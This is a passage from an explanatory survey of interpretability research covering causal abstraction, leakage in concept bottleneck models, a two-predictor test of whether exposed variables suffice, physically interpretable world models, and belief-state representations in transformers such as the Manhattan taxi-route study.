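A linear map also does not always single out one algorithm. Suppose a network stores x, y and z in separate units and adds all three at the output. If we measure x + y along a single direction and swap its value in the earlier example, x and y each rise by 3 and the output becomes 12. The hypothesis that the network first computes x + y therefore gets a perfect score, even though the network never computes that sum separately. The same is true of the hypotheses that it first computes x + z or y + z.

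### Is screening off just as easy to satisfy?

A purely predictive criterion is also trivially easy to satisfy if we can read the exposed variables from a network using any map we like. If a layer keeps all the information about the input, it screens off the network's output from that input, even if the network is untrained. We could also pack a hundred ten-digit sensor readings into a single 1,000-digit number. This variable would screen off everything that the readings do, but nobody could use it.

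Limiting the number of bits instead of the number of variables prevents this kind of packing, because the thousand-digit number counts as one variable but can contain up to about 3,322 bits. A designer could still write a short summary in an unreadable code.

Once we have fixed the exposed variables and the target, the predictive criterion can be tested, because data can refute the claim that the exposed variables are enough to predict the target. In the earlier example of a sensor that sticks, the old reading still gives 0.469 bits about the next one after we know the valve's state. No choice of map can change this, because it is a fact about the valve and the sensor. By contrast, it is trivial to claim that a network "has" some variable merely because a powerful enough probe can extract it.

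### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis works

An accuracy of 78 per cent could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere or completely right for most inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a way to tell which. They keep only the inputs the network answers correctly, find a candidate alignment, and link two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions. They then look for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

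In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c each record whether two parts of the input match or differ. The model was 99.7 per cent accurate on new examples. The researchers then looked for a representation of the final answer in the middle of the network and found a candidate with an interchange accuracy of about 0.78.

The inputs fell into two groups according to whether "a and b" was true. When it was false, the answer was c, so a part of the network that contained only c could be mistaken for the final answer. If a, b and c are independent and each is true half the time, swapping only c would match the hypothesis in about 81 per cent of cases, which is close to the observed score.

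Li and colleagues saw from the grouping that their hypothesis needed "a and b" as a separate variable. They added it, repeated the procedure, and found that a was also missing. Adding a recovered the whole structure of the formula. This was an easy test because the network's designers knew that structure in advance, but it shows how a partial failure can suggest which variable to add.

A hypothesis that works on all the tested inputs can still fail on others. In the discussion of *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a contributor notes that we can always construct a second model that behaves identically on the tested inputs but differently on one other input. Generalising therefore requires some assumption about which differences are plausible.

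### Discovering the variables without a hypothesis

All these tests require someone to propose an algorithm first. This works for addition, which people understand, but not for a network that predicts how proteins fold. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level variables directly from detailed measurements.

They assume that many of the detailed variables affect one another only through a few hidden factors. Suppose six valves affect four pumps only through the level of a tank. If the records include only the valves and pumps, the causal graph needs 24 arrows, one from each valve to each pump. Adding the tank's level as a factor reduces this to ten arrows, six leading into it and four leading out. The factor also screens off the pumps from the valves, although it was not on the original list of variables.

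Saulus and colleagues prove that such factors form a causal abstraction of the detailed system if no randomness affects them directly. To identify the factors from data, they add an "anchor" assumption that each factor has some variables that influence it and no other factor, and some that it alone influences. The analyst doesn't have to know which variables these are. With further assumptions, the data determine the whole high-level model, apart from simple changes such as relabelling the factors.

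Saulus and colleagues checked the theory on simulated systems with known factors, then examined the factors the method found in a network trained on arithmetic. The second test was qualitative, so it gives limited evidence about networks that nobody understands. The anchor assumption could also easily fail in a network where every neuron contributes to several concepts. And because the method is designed to find a general model, it may find factors irrelevant to a particular user. Saulus and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that builds the simple model around a chosen target, which is closer to what an interface designer needs.

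### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often make stronger causal claims than their evidence allows. They use Pearl's "ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactuals, and their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around these refusals.

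| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | We can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer causes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the main mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
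| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have worked on that prompt | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Activations that predict refusal may not cause it, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. An earlier layer could represent some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, and even perfect predictive accuracy on observational data would not rule this out.

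Joshi and colleagues find similar gaps in common methods. A written description can predict where a network's feature will be active without showing that the feature affects the output. Such descriptions can even score well on random structure. If disabling a circuit changes a behaviour, the circuit matters under the tested conditions, but other circuits may matter too.

Joshi and colleagues use two iron filings, one of which is magnetised, to show why the available interventions limit what researchers can recover. The filings look and weigh the same, and it takes a magnet to tell them apart. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers can't tell which one a feature represents until they find or create cases where only one changes.

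Methods can work without such a guarantee. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that concepts taken from a network have helped chess grandmasters improve, and that researchers have made language models refuse requests by adding a particular direction to their activations. But they also cite directions that predicted a concept accurately but didn't reliably change the model's behaviour, and circuits that stopped explaining a behaviour when the data changed. Success on one set of prompts is good evidence about similar prompts, and the ladder helps researchers decide what to test before relying on the method elsewhere.

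An interface could show this distinction by labeling each variable as a gauge or a control. Observational evidence is enough to label a variable as a gauge, but a designer should label it as a control only after changing it and seeing the target respond.

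## How can one test whether an interpretable model exposes enough?

A designer who has labelled each variable as a gauge or a control still needs to know whether the variables together are enough. Concept bottleneck models are a good test case because they are built on the assumption that a short list of named concepts contains all the information in the input that matters for the output. Researchers have measured how badly this assumption can fail.

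### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea and showed how to build such a model from any neural network. An encoder gives each concept a score, and a head turns those scores into an output. Training requires examples with concept labels, but the finished model needs only the input.

There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the head learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, the head learns from the scores of an already trained encoder. In joint training, both parts learn together, so the encoder can adjust its scores to improve the head's predictions.

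Koh and colleagues graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and identified 200 species of bird from photographs using 112 concepts, such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 grades, slightly better than a standard network's 0.441. On the birds, the standard network was wrong 17.5 per cent of the time, the joint model 19.9 per cent and the independent model 24.0 per cent. The models got only about 3 per cent of the bird concepts wrong. A user could correct a concept, for example by telling the model that an apparent bone spur was a flaw in the image, and the head would revise its answer.

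The bird data, however, make the concepts look more informative about species than they are. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every photograph of a crow received the label "black wings". The labels therefore depended only on the species, which makes the species much easier to recover from them. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) report that a head trained on all 112 true labels identifies every bird correctly. Labels that described each photograph separately would probably give lower accuracy.

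### Incompleteness and leakage

Let X be the input, Y the correct answer, C the true concepts and Ĉ the encoder's scores. By construction, Ĉ screens off the model's answer from X, but that doesn't guarantee that C screens off Y from X or that Ĉ means the same as C.

A list of concepts is incomplete if the input still carries information about the answer once the true concepts are known:

I(Y;X|C) > 0.

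A list that omits "has scales", for instance, will make it hard to recognise reptiles.

Leakage occurs when the scores carry information about the answer that the true concepts lack:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) > 0.

This is possible because a score is usually a decimal rather than a yes or no. Suppose an encoder scores "black wings" at 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores are correct, and a screen would show "black wings" for both birds, but the head can use the difference to tell them apart. A user who sees only the words can't predict which answer the model will give.

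The encoder calculates its scores from the input, so they can't carry more information about the answer than the input does. It follows that

I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ I(Y;X|C).

Leakage in this sense can therefore never exceed incompleteness, and a complete list leaves nothing to leak.

Even when the list of concepts is complete, a score can carry information beyond the concept it is labelled with. Parisini and colleagues use a task with two concepts in which the answer is "yes" if either is present. Suppose each is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the first concept then removes 0.311 of the 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the answer. But the encoder might give the first concept a score of 0.9 when it is present, 0.4 when only the second is present and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding this score always gives the right value for the first concept, but the unrounded score also determines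 the answer. The head can therefore ignore the second score, and if it does, a user who corrects the second concept will see no change.

Parisini and colleagues therefore measure leakage one concept at a time. Their concepts-task score is how much more information a concept's score carries about the answer than the true concept does, divided by the total uncertainty about the answer. In this example it is (0.811 − 0.311)/0.811, or about 0.62, even though I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero. A companion score measures the extra information that two concepts' scores carry about each other. A designer needs both the joint measure, which detects information missing from the list, and the separate scores, which detect misleading labels.

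### How large the failures are

An incomplete list of concepts can make a model much less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports an experiment that kept only 22 of the bird concepts. A model with very little leakage identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 extra unnamed variables alongside the 22 concepts identified 73.3 per cent. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, so concept accuracy did not show how much the second model relied on information outside the list.

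Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether a model's internal scores carry information about factors they had left off the list of concepts, such as an object's horizontal position. They trained one classifier to predict each omitted factor from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the concepts and the scores. The second classifier's improvement over the first estimates I(N;Z|C), where N is the omitted factor, Z the scores and C the true concepts. They report it as a share of the factor's entropy. They also trained models with a penalty for storing anything in a score beyond its own concept. The table shows this share, in per cent, for ordinary concept bottleneck models and for those under the heaviest penalty.

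| Data | Omitted information kept, ordinary | Omitted information kept, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (objects) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

In the first two rows, the task was to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts were weak predictors of it. The ordinary models were still nearly perfect, so almost all of their success must have come from information outside the concepts. These cases are deliberately extreme. The photographs are closer to ordinary use, and the penalty reduced accuracy on them by only two to four points. But on CIFAR-10 the penalty also removed hardly any of the information outside the concepts, so the small drop in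 accuracy doesn't show that the concepts were nearly complete.

Leakage may not show up in the usual scores. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial images, and both predicted essentially every concept and every answer correctly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, which should have made no difference. One model's accuracy stayed perfect, but the other's fell by 67 percentage points because its head depended on details that the true values don't contain. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this kind of drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

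The experiments also tested two possible causes of leakage, missing concepts and a head too simple for the task. Removing concepts reduced the accuracy of a head trained on the true concept values from nearly 100 per cent to between 66 and 84 per cent, and models trained with these shorter lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using too simple a head also increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons, even though the list was complete. If the answer depends on a combination of concepts and the head can only add up weighted scores, training can reward the encoder for computing the combination itself and encoding it in a score.

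A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model exposes enough. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task scores of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for a fourth design. The fourth design predicts the answer directly from the image, so it can do the task without encoding extra information in its concepts. Each score comes from a single training run, but more runs wouldn't fix this problem with the fourth design.

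### Is some leakage acceptable?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be "benign", because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and few people will use a model that is much less accurate than the alternative. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra part of the representation supplies the information missing from the concepts, and if the information about each concept stays in a known place, so that a user can correct the concept without disturbing the rest.

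To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong answers when every concept has its true value. Trained with this penalty, the model with 500 extra variables responded well to corrections, and its head used the concepts much as a conventional head does. On average, 4.31 of the five most heavily weighted variables for each species matched those of the model with little leakage, compared with 2.01 without the penalty. Two models with little leakage, trained from different random starting points, matched on an average of 4.45.

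Parisini and colleagues take the opposite view for high-risk uses. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in its score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may erase those signs and change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade. They advise designers to first train heads on the true concepts. If even a very flexible head performs poorly, and no more concepts are available, they would conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model.

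The separate residual in Espinosa Zarlenga's model largely avoids the risk of erasing hidden information, but it doesn't solve the interface problem, because the 22 concepts still don't screen off the model's answer from the photograph. A model that uses only 22 yes-or-no concepts is wrong more often, but a user who sees those concepts and knows the head's rule can work out every answer it gives. Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions therefore isn't quite right. The choice between the two models depends on whether the user most needs to predict the model's answer or to identify the bird. A designer could serve both needs by showing the answer from the concepts alone beside the full model's answer, so that the user can see when the hidden variables have changed the result.

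It may also be possible to reduce leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds the square of the concepts-task difference to the training loss. The squared term penalises a score that carries too little information about the answer as well as one that carries too much. However, such a penalty can't fix an incomplete list of concepts, because it doesn't add any.

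### A test with two predictors

The same measurements work for any interface, whether or not it belongs to a neural network. The test has five steps:

1. Name the target behaviour and the cases in which the user will need to predict it. Rare faults need a test of their own, since an average over all cases hides them.
2. Fit one predictor of the target on the exposed variables, and another on the exposed variables plus the raw input.
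3. Compare their average losses on cases that neither predictor has seen.
4. Remove the exposed variables one at a time, refit the first predictor and see how much its loss rises.
5. Repeat the comparison on data from different conditions.

The loss for one case is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 80 per cent gives a loss of about 0.32 bits.

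Suppose a plant's tank overflows on 15 per cent of days, and the control panel shows the noon water level, the inflow and the outdoor temperature. The task is to predict whether the tank will overflow by midnight. A predictor that uses only the 15 per cent figure has a loss of 0.61 bits a day. The loss falls to 0.40 bits with the three displayed variables, and to 0.31 bits when the predictor also uses the plant's full sensor log.

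The difference, 0.09 bits, estimates how much information about the overflow the panel omits. The panel supplies 0.61 − 0.40 = 0.21 bits and the full log supplies 0.61 − 0.31 = 0.30 bits, so the panel provides about 70 per cent of the information that the second predictor could extract.

This estimate needs a condition. A predictor's expected loss is the uncertainty that its inputs leave about the target, plus a penalty for the predictor's own mistakes. The penalty is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecasts, so it can't be negative. If a is the first predictor's penalty and b the second's, then

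0.40 − 0.31 = I(Y;X|C) + a − b.

If the first predictor is as good as the exposed variables allow, then a is zero and the missing information is 0.09 + b bits, which is at least 0.09. If a is 0.06, the missing information could be as little as 0.03 bits.

Chance also affects the result. If the daily difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, a test on 2,500 independent days has a standard error of 0.016 bits, so a difference of 0.09 bits is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 days, the standard error would be 0.08 bits, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

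For a concept bottleneck model, a third predictor can separate leakage from the rest of the incompleteness. Suppose the losses of 0.40 and 0.31 bits came from such a model, with the true concepts as the exposed variables. If a predictor that uses both the true concepts and the encoder's scores has a loss of 0.34 bits, about 0.06 of the missing 0.09 bits are leaking through the scores. The other 0.03 bits are in the input, but the model doesn't pass them to its head.

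The designer can run the test on the model's own answers as well as on the correct ones. If the screen shows exactly the scores that the head uses, the architecture guarantees a result of zero, so the result is uninformative. If the screen rounds those scores to "yes" or "no", the test measures how much of the model's behaviour the rounding hides.

### How weak predictors mislead

A poor predictor can make a good interface look bad. Suppose an alarm sounds exactly when two valves are in different positions, each valve is open half the time, and the valves move independently. A panel that shows both valves is enough to predict the alarm perfectly. But a predictor that can only add up weighted evidence from each valve will have a loss of one bit, because neither position on its own changes the odds. If the sensor log contains the alarm's electrical current, the predictor that uses the log will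 have a loss of zero, and the test will wrongly indicate that the panel is missing a full bit of information.

The same weakness can make a bad interface look good. Suppose the panel shows only one valve, and the log adds the other valve's position but not the alarm's current. The second predictor has to compare the two positions. If it can only add up weighted evidence, its loss is one bit, the same as the first predictor's. The test therefore detects no missing information, even though the panel omits the whole bit.

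Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, examined this problem using artificial data with controlled leakage. They estimated I(Y;Ĉ|C) from the losses of two predictors, and compared the results of fitting them with a small neural network, a random forest and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees). They varied the noise and the number of examples, concepts and input features. The estimates nearly always fell as the true leakage fell, but some methods were much more erratic than others, and XGBoost was the most reliable.

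A few of their estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. In the formula above, this happens when b is larger than the missing information plus a. This is especially likely when the raw input has thousands of variables and there are few examples, because the second predictor may learn accidental patterns and do worse than the first. Makonnen and colleagues treat negative values as a sign that something is wrong with the estimator. They also adjust each predictor's confidence on separate data, because a predictor that usually picks the right answer but is far too confident will have a misleadingly high loss.

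A designer should therefore try several kinds of predictor for each set of inputs and keep the best, choosing it on data separate from the final test. It also helps to build the second predictor by adding the raw input to the first, so that it starts with everything the first has learned. Even then, a result near zero doesn't prove that the raw input contains nothing more, because these predictors may have missed something.

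### Removing variables and changing conditions

The fourth step checks whether each exposed variable is needed. Suppose the panel's loss rises from 0.40 to 0.55 bits without the water level and to 0.46 without the inflow, but stays at 0.40 without the temperature. The designer can then drop the temperature. Because two variables may be copies of each other, the designer should remove one variable at a time and refit before considering the next.

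Removing concepts can also reveal that a model doesn't depend on them. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) stated that a model should become significantly less accurate as its list of concepts shrinks, because one concept is rarely enough. This doesn't always happen with concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the bird data in which removing up to 90 per cent of the concepts left such a model's accuracy essentially the same. The remaining concepts can't have contained all the information the model needed, so the model must have carried it in the extra numbers.

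To find what is missing from an interface, the designer can add hidden variables to the first predictor. If adding a pump's vibration reduces the panel's loss from 0.40 to 0.33 bits, vibration accounts for most of the missing 0.09 bits. The designer may also need to test pairs of variables, as in the example of the alarm with two valves.

The final step tests whether the variables are still enough when conditions change. Suppose the outlet pump almost never fails at the first plant but often fails at a second. Adding the pump's state to the panel would improve predictions only a little at the first plant but a great deal at the second. Testing the old predictors unchanged on data from the second plant shows whether a user's existing habits will still work. Refitting both predictors on that data shows whether the variables are still enough. If the old predictor fails but the refitted pair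 has almost equal losses, the user needs new instructions but can keep the same panel.

All five steps test prediction. Testing whether the model uses a variable also requires changing that variable, either by correcting concepts or through the interchange interventions described earlier.

### Definitions that require sufficiency

Some recent definitions of interpretability include the condition that this test measures. Barbiero and colleagues (2025), for example, require the concepts to screen off the output from every other variable. They prove that a user can verify agreement with the model without checking every possible input if and only if a smaller set of variables meets this condition, keeps the relevant information and has a sound translation. They treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so a model can be partly interpretable if the agreement holds for only some inputs.

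A follow-up, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, proposes four conditions:

- The user can predict the model's outputs.
- A summary Z with much less entropy than the input X keeps everything relevant to the output, so that I(Y;X|Z) = 0.
- The model's variables mean the same as the user's words for them.
- The model has a form that the user can reason about, such as a weighted sum.

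Barbiero and colleagues argue that the first condition isn't sufficient on its own, because a user might predict the outputs correctly without understanding how the model reaches them. The second condition excludes methods that only assign credit to the raw inputs, such as Shapley values, because these methods don't provide a smaller set of variables to check.

A leaky concept bottleneck model shows why the second and third conditions need to be separate. Its scores screen off its output from the input, so they can satisfy the second condition. They fail the third if a score labelled "black wings" also indicates whether the bird is a crow or a raven. Rounding the scores to "yes" or "no" removes that extra information but may leave the model unable to distinguish the two birds. The rounded model could then satisfy all four conditions and still classify birds poorly, because the conditions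 concern only the model's own outputs.

The definitions also require the missing information to be exactly or approximately zero, without setting a tolerance. The two-predictor test measures how much is missing, but the designer still has to decide whether 0.09 bits is too much for the task.

### World models with physical variables

A world model is a network that predicts future observations from present ones and from the actions an agent takes. Engineers use such models to train robots and self-driving cars in simulation. Their internal variables usually don't correspond to physical quantities such as position and speed, so an engineer can't easily check whether a prediction obeys the laws of motion. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, propose four remedies:

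- Divide the internal variables into groups with different physical roles.
- Make the variables respond to changes in a scene that matter and ignore those that don't.
- Use whatever supervision is available, from exact measurements to rough ranges or none at all.
- Divide the model's outputs into parts that are easier to verify.

For a self-driving car, the first principle might lead to one group for the motion of the car and its surroundings, another for interactions with other road users, and a third for anything else relevant. Peper and colleagues report small experiments on two benchmarks that support each principle.

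Stated precisely, the second principle is that the model should satisfy enc(f(x)) = g(enc(x)), where enc(x) is the internal description of an image x, f is a change to the image, and g is the corresponding change to the description. If f moves the car one metre to the left, g should subtract one metre from its position. If f only changes the clouds, the description of the car's motion should stay the same. Peper and colleagues note that the right choice depends on the task. The normal controller may be able to ignore the sky, but a backup controller for bad weather can't.

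These principles help give the variables a physical meaning, but none of them requires the named variables to be enough. The network may come to depend heavily on the group for "anything else", which plays the same role as the 500 unnamed variables in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model. An engineer can measure this dependence by predicting the car's future position from the physical groups alone, then with the remaining group added. If the loss hardly changes, the engineer has reason to rely on the physical variables for that prediction. If the loss is much higher without the remaining group, the named variables are missing something that affects the car's path, and a safety check that examines only those variables could overlook it.

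## Do trained networks track the state that predicts the future?

Engineers chose the physical variables in the last section's world models. Most networks are trained without such choices, by learning to predict the next token (a word, letter or other symbol) in a long sequence. A designer who wants to expose a sufficient summary of a network's past inputs first needs to know whether the network computes one. Researchers can check this on data whose structure they already know, but their results seem at first to conflict.

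### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token with each move. The probabilities depend only on the current state, so that state screens off the future from the past. An observer who sees only the tokens can't read the state but can work out how probable each state is. This list of probabilities is the belief state. Because

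P(future | past) = Σ P(state | past) × P(future | state),

the belief state is a sufficient summary of the past for the whole future, and it is closely related to the causal states described earlier. After each token x, Bayes's rule gives the update:

new belief in state j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × P(x and a move to j | i).

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. The observer starts with no idea where the process is in its cycle.

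| Digits seen | Belief that the next digit is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random one | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

All three beliefs give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for the one after. A summary that kept only the next-digit forecast would therefore lose information needed for the second forecast.

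### A fractal in a small transformer

The main experiment by Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits its new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A gives the first state a probability of 0.85. If a B follows, the probabilities of the three states become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Because these probabilities add up to one, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

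The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next letter. Each of its four layers passes on a list of 64 numbers, called activations. They recorded the final layer's activations for every possible input, then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best matched the three beliefs. The results formed the fractal when plotted in the triangle.

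The fractal emerged gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary activations.

In this process, however, the next-letter forecast determines the belief, so the experiment can't show which of the two the network represents. A second process separates them. It emits two random digits, then a third that records whether they differ, and repeats. It has 36 possible beliefs, and many of them share a next-digit forecast. The distances between the decoded beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-digit forecasts. (R² is the proportion of variation that a fit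 explains, so 1 is perfect.)

This worked only when the regression could use all the layers at once, which also gave it more numbers to fit with. The final layer only has to produce the next-digit forecast, so it can discard everything else. Someone looking for a summary of the longer future should therefore search all the layers together.

Shai and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a distinction with no effect on the next token may affect a later one, so a network that discarded it would eventually predict worse. They offer this as a hypothesis for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens instead of carrying everything forward. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require the linear representation that training produced. The experiments did not test whether the networks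 used the beliefs they represented.

### Language models and ordinary text

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six openly available language models without training them further. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, and the language model had to infer the process from the letters. For each combination of language model and process, a linear regression recovered the beliefs from the best layer with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

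Part of this success has a simpler explanation, because the regression could recover beliefs calculated from the last few letters surprisingly well even when the letters came from a process with little or no memory. But it usually did better on sequences from the full processes once the calculation included enough letters. In two of the four families of processes, the activations also predicted the beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did, so the models represented more than those probabilities.

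To test whether the models used this information, Balcells and colleagues changed the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief. Changes in the last third of the layers moved the model's forecast close to the one the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief didn't move it towards that forecast. But every belief includes a forecast of the next letter, and the changes may have worked through that part alone. It remains unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. A designer could reasonably display such a belief to users, but has less evidence that users could steer the model by changing it.

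The same test is difficult on real text because nobody knows the true hidden states of ordinary English. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a known hidden state. A program pushed a language model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions while the model generated ordinary-looking documents. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller network on the text alone.

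A regression on the smaller network's activations identified the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with full access to the first model. The R² for the beliefs was 0.49, but a control network trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising each direction's effect on the text, and only a little from learning how the directions follow one another.

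The stronger evidence for the ring came from the average activations for each direction. Jerpelea used only tokens before the first change of direction, so that traces of a neighbouring direction couldn't create a ring by themselves. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight points on a ring, the true order fitted these averages best, but it did not stand out in either control network.

In this case, a researcher still planted the hidden state. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for belief states in language models trained on real text and describes its results as preliminary. A designer therefore can't yet assume that a model trained on natural language contains a belief state that can be read.

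### Taxi routes in Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a network's outputs rather than using regression to look for beliefs inside it. The network should allow the same continuations after two histories if they lead to the same state, and different continuations if they lead to different states. This criterion resembles the definition of a causal state, except that it depends on which futures are possible, not on how probable they are.

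Checking only the next token can miss serious errors. In the researchers' example, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time.

For their main test, they trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

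The compression test used two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and generated 30 continuations from one of them. The network passed if it also gave every step of every continuation a probability above 1 per cent after the other route. The distinction test used pairs of different states. Its recall score is the proportion of continuations separating the two states in the real city that also separated them for the network.

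| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first two columns suggest that all three networks had learned the city's layout, but the last two suggest they had not. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes, it included streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others. Detours also reduced the share of valid journeys. When 1 per cent of turns were replaced with the legal turn the network rated least likely, the shortest-route network's share fell from 99 to 66 per cent. The random-walk network handled detours far better, with 93 per cent of its journeys valid when half the turns were replaced and 51 per cent when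 three-quarters were.

The compression test is strict, since one bad continuation out of 30 counts as a failure. If continuations failed independently, a failure rate of 2.3 per cent per continuation would produce the random-walk network's score of 0.50. Strictness is a less convincing explanation for the shortest-route networks' results, because they did badly on both kinds of test.

The training data also mattered in the board game Othello, where a network trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 for compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Strong players and efficient drivers visit only a small part of what is possible. A designer who hopes to read a system's full state from a network should therefore check whether the training data reached each state by many routes.

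### A second look inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map in the random-walk network's activations. At the best layer, they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also showed that the network used this map. When they changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the network's next turn was the one that led from there to the destination. This worked in at least one test case for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test.

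Individual streets were somewhat harder to recover. After the researchers inserted an intersection and supplied a legal turn, the correct next intersection showed the largest increase for 76.6 per cent of streets and one of the five largest for 93.3 per cent. The network also had what they call a goal compass, a representation of the direction to the destination. With the compass removed, the network still made legal turns, but distant destinations were much harder to reach.

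The network took streets that don't exist because it stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, a wrong intersection can become the most active and raise the probability of turns that are illegal at the true one. This happened mostly on journeys unlike those in training. Training journeys typically began nine moves from the destination, while those used to reconstruct the map began 32 moves away. Of these longer journeys, 8.5 per cent included an illegal turn. Removing the interference from the position signal cut the probability of an illegal move by between 63 and 90 per cent in each of the four main types of failure.

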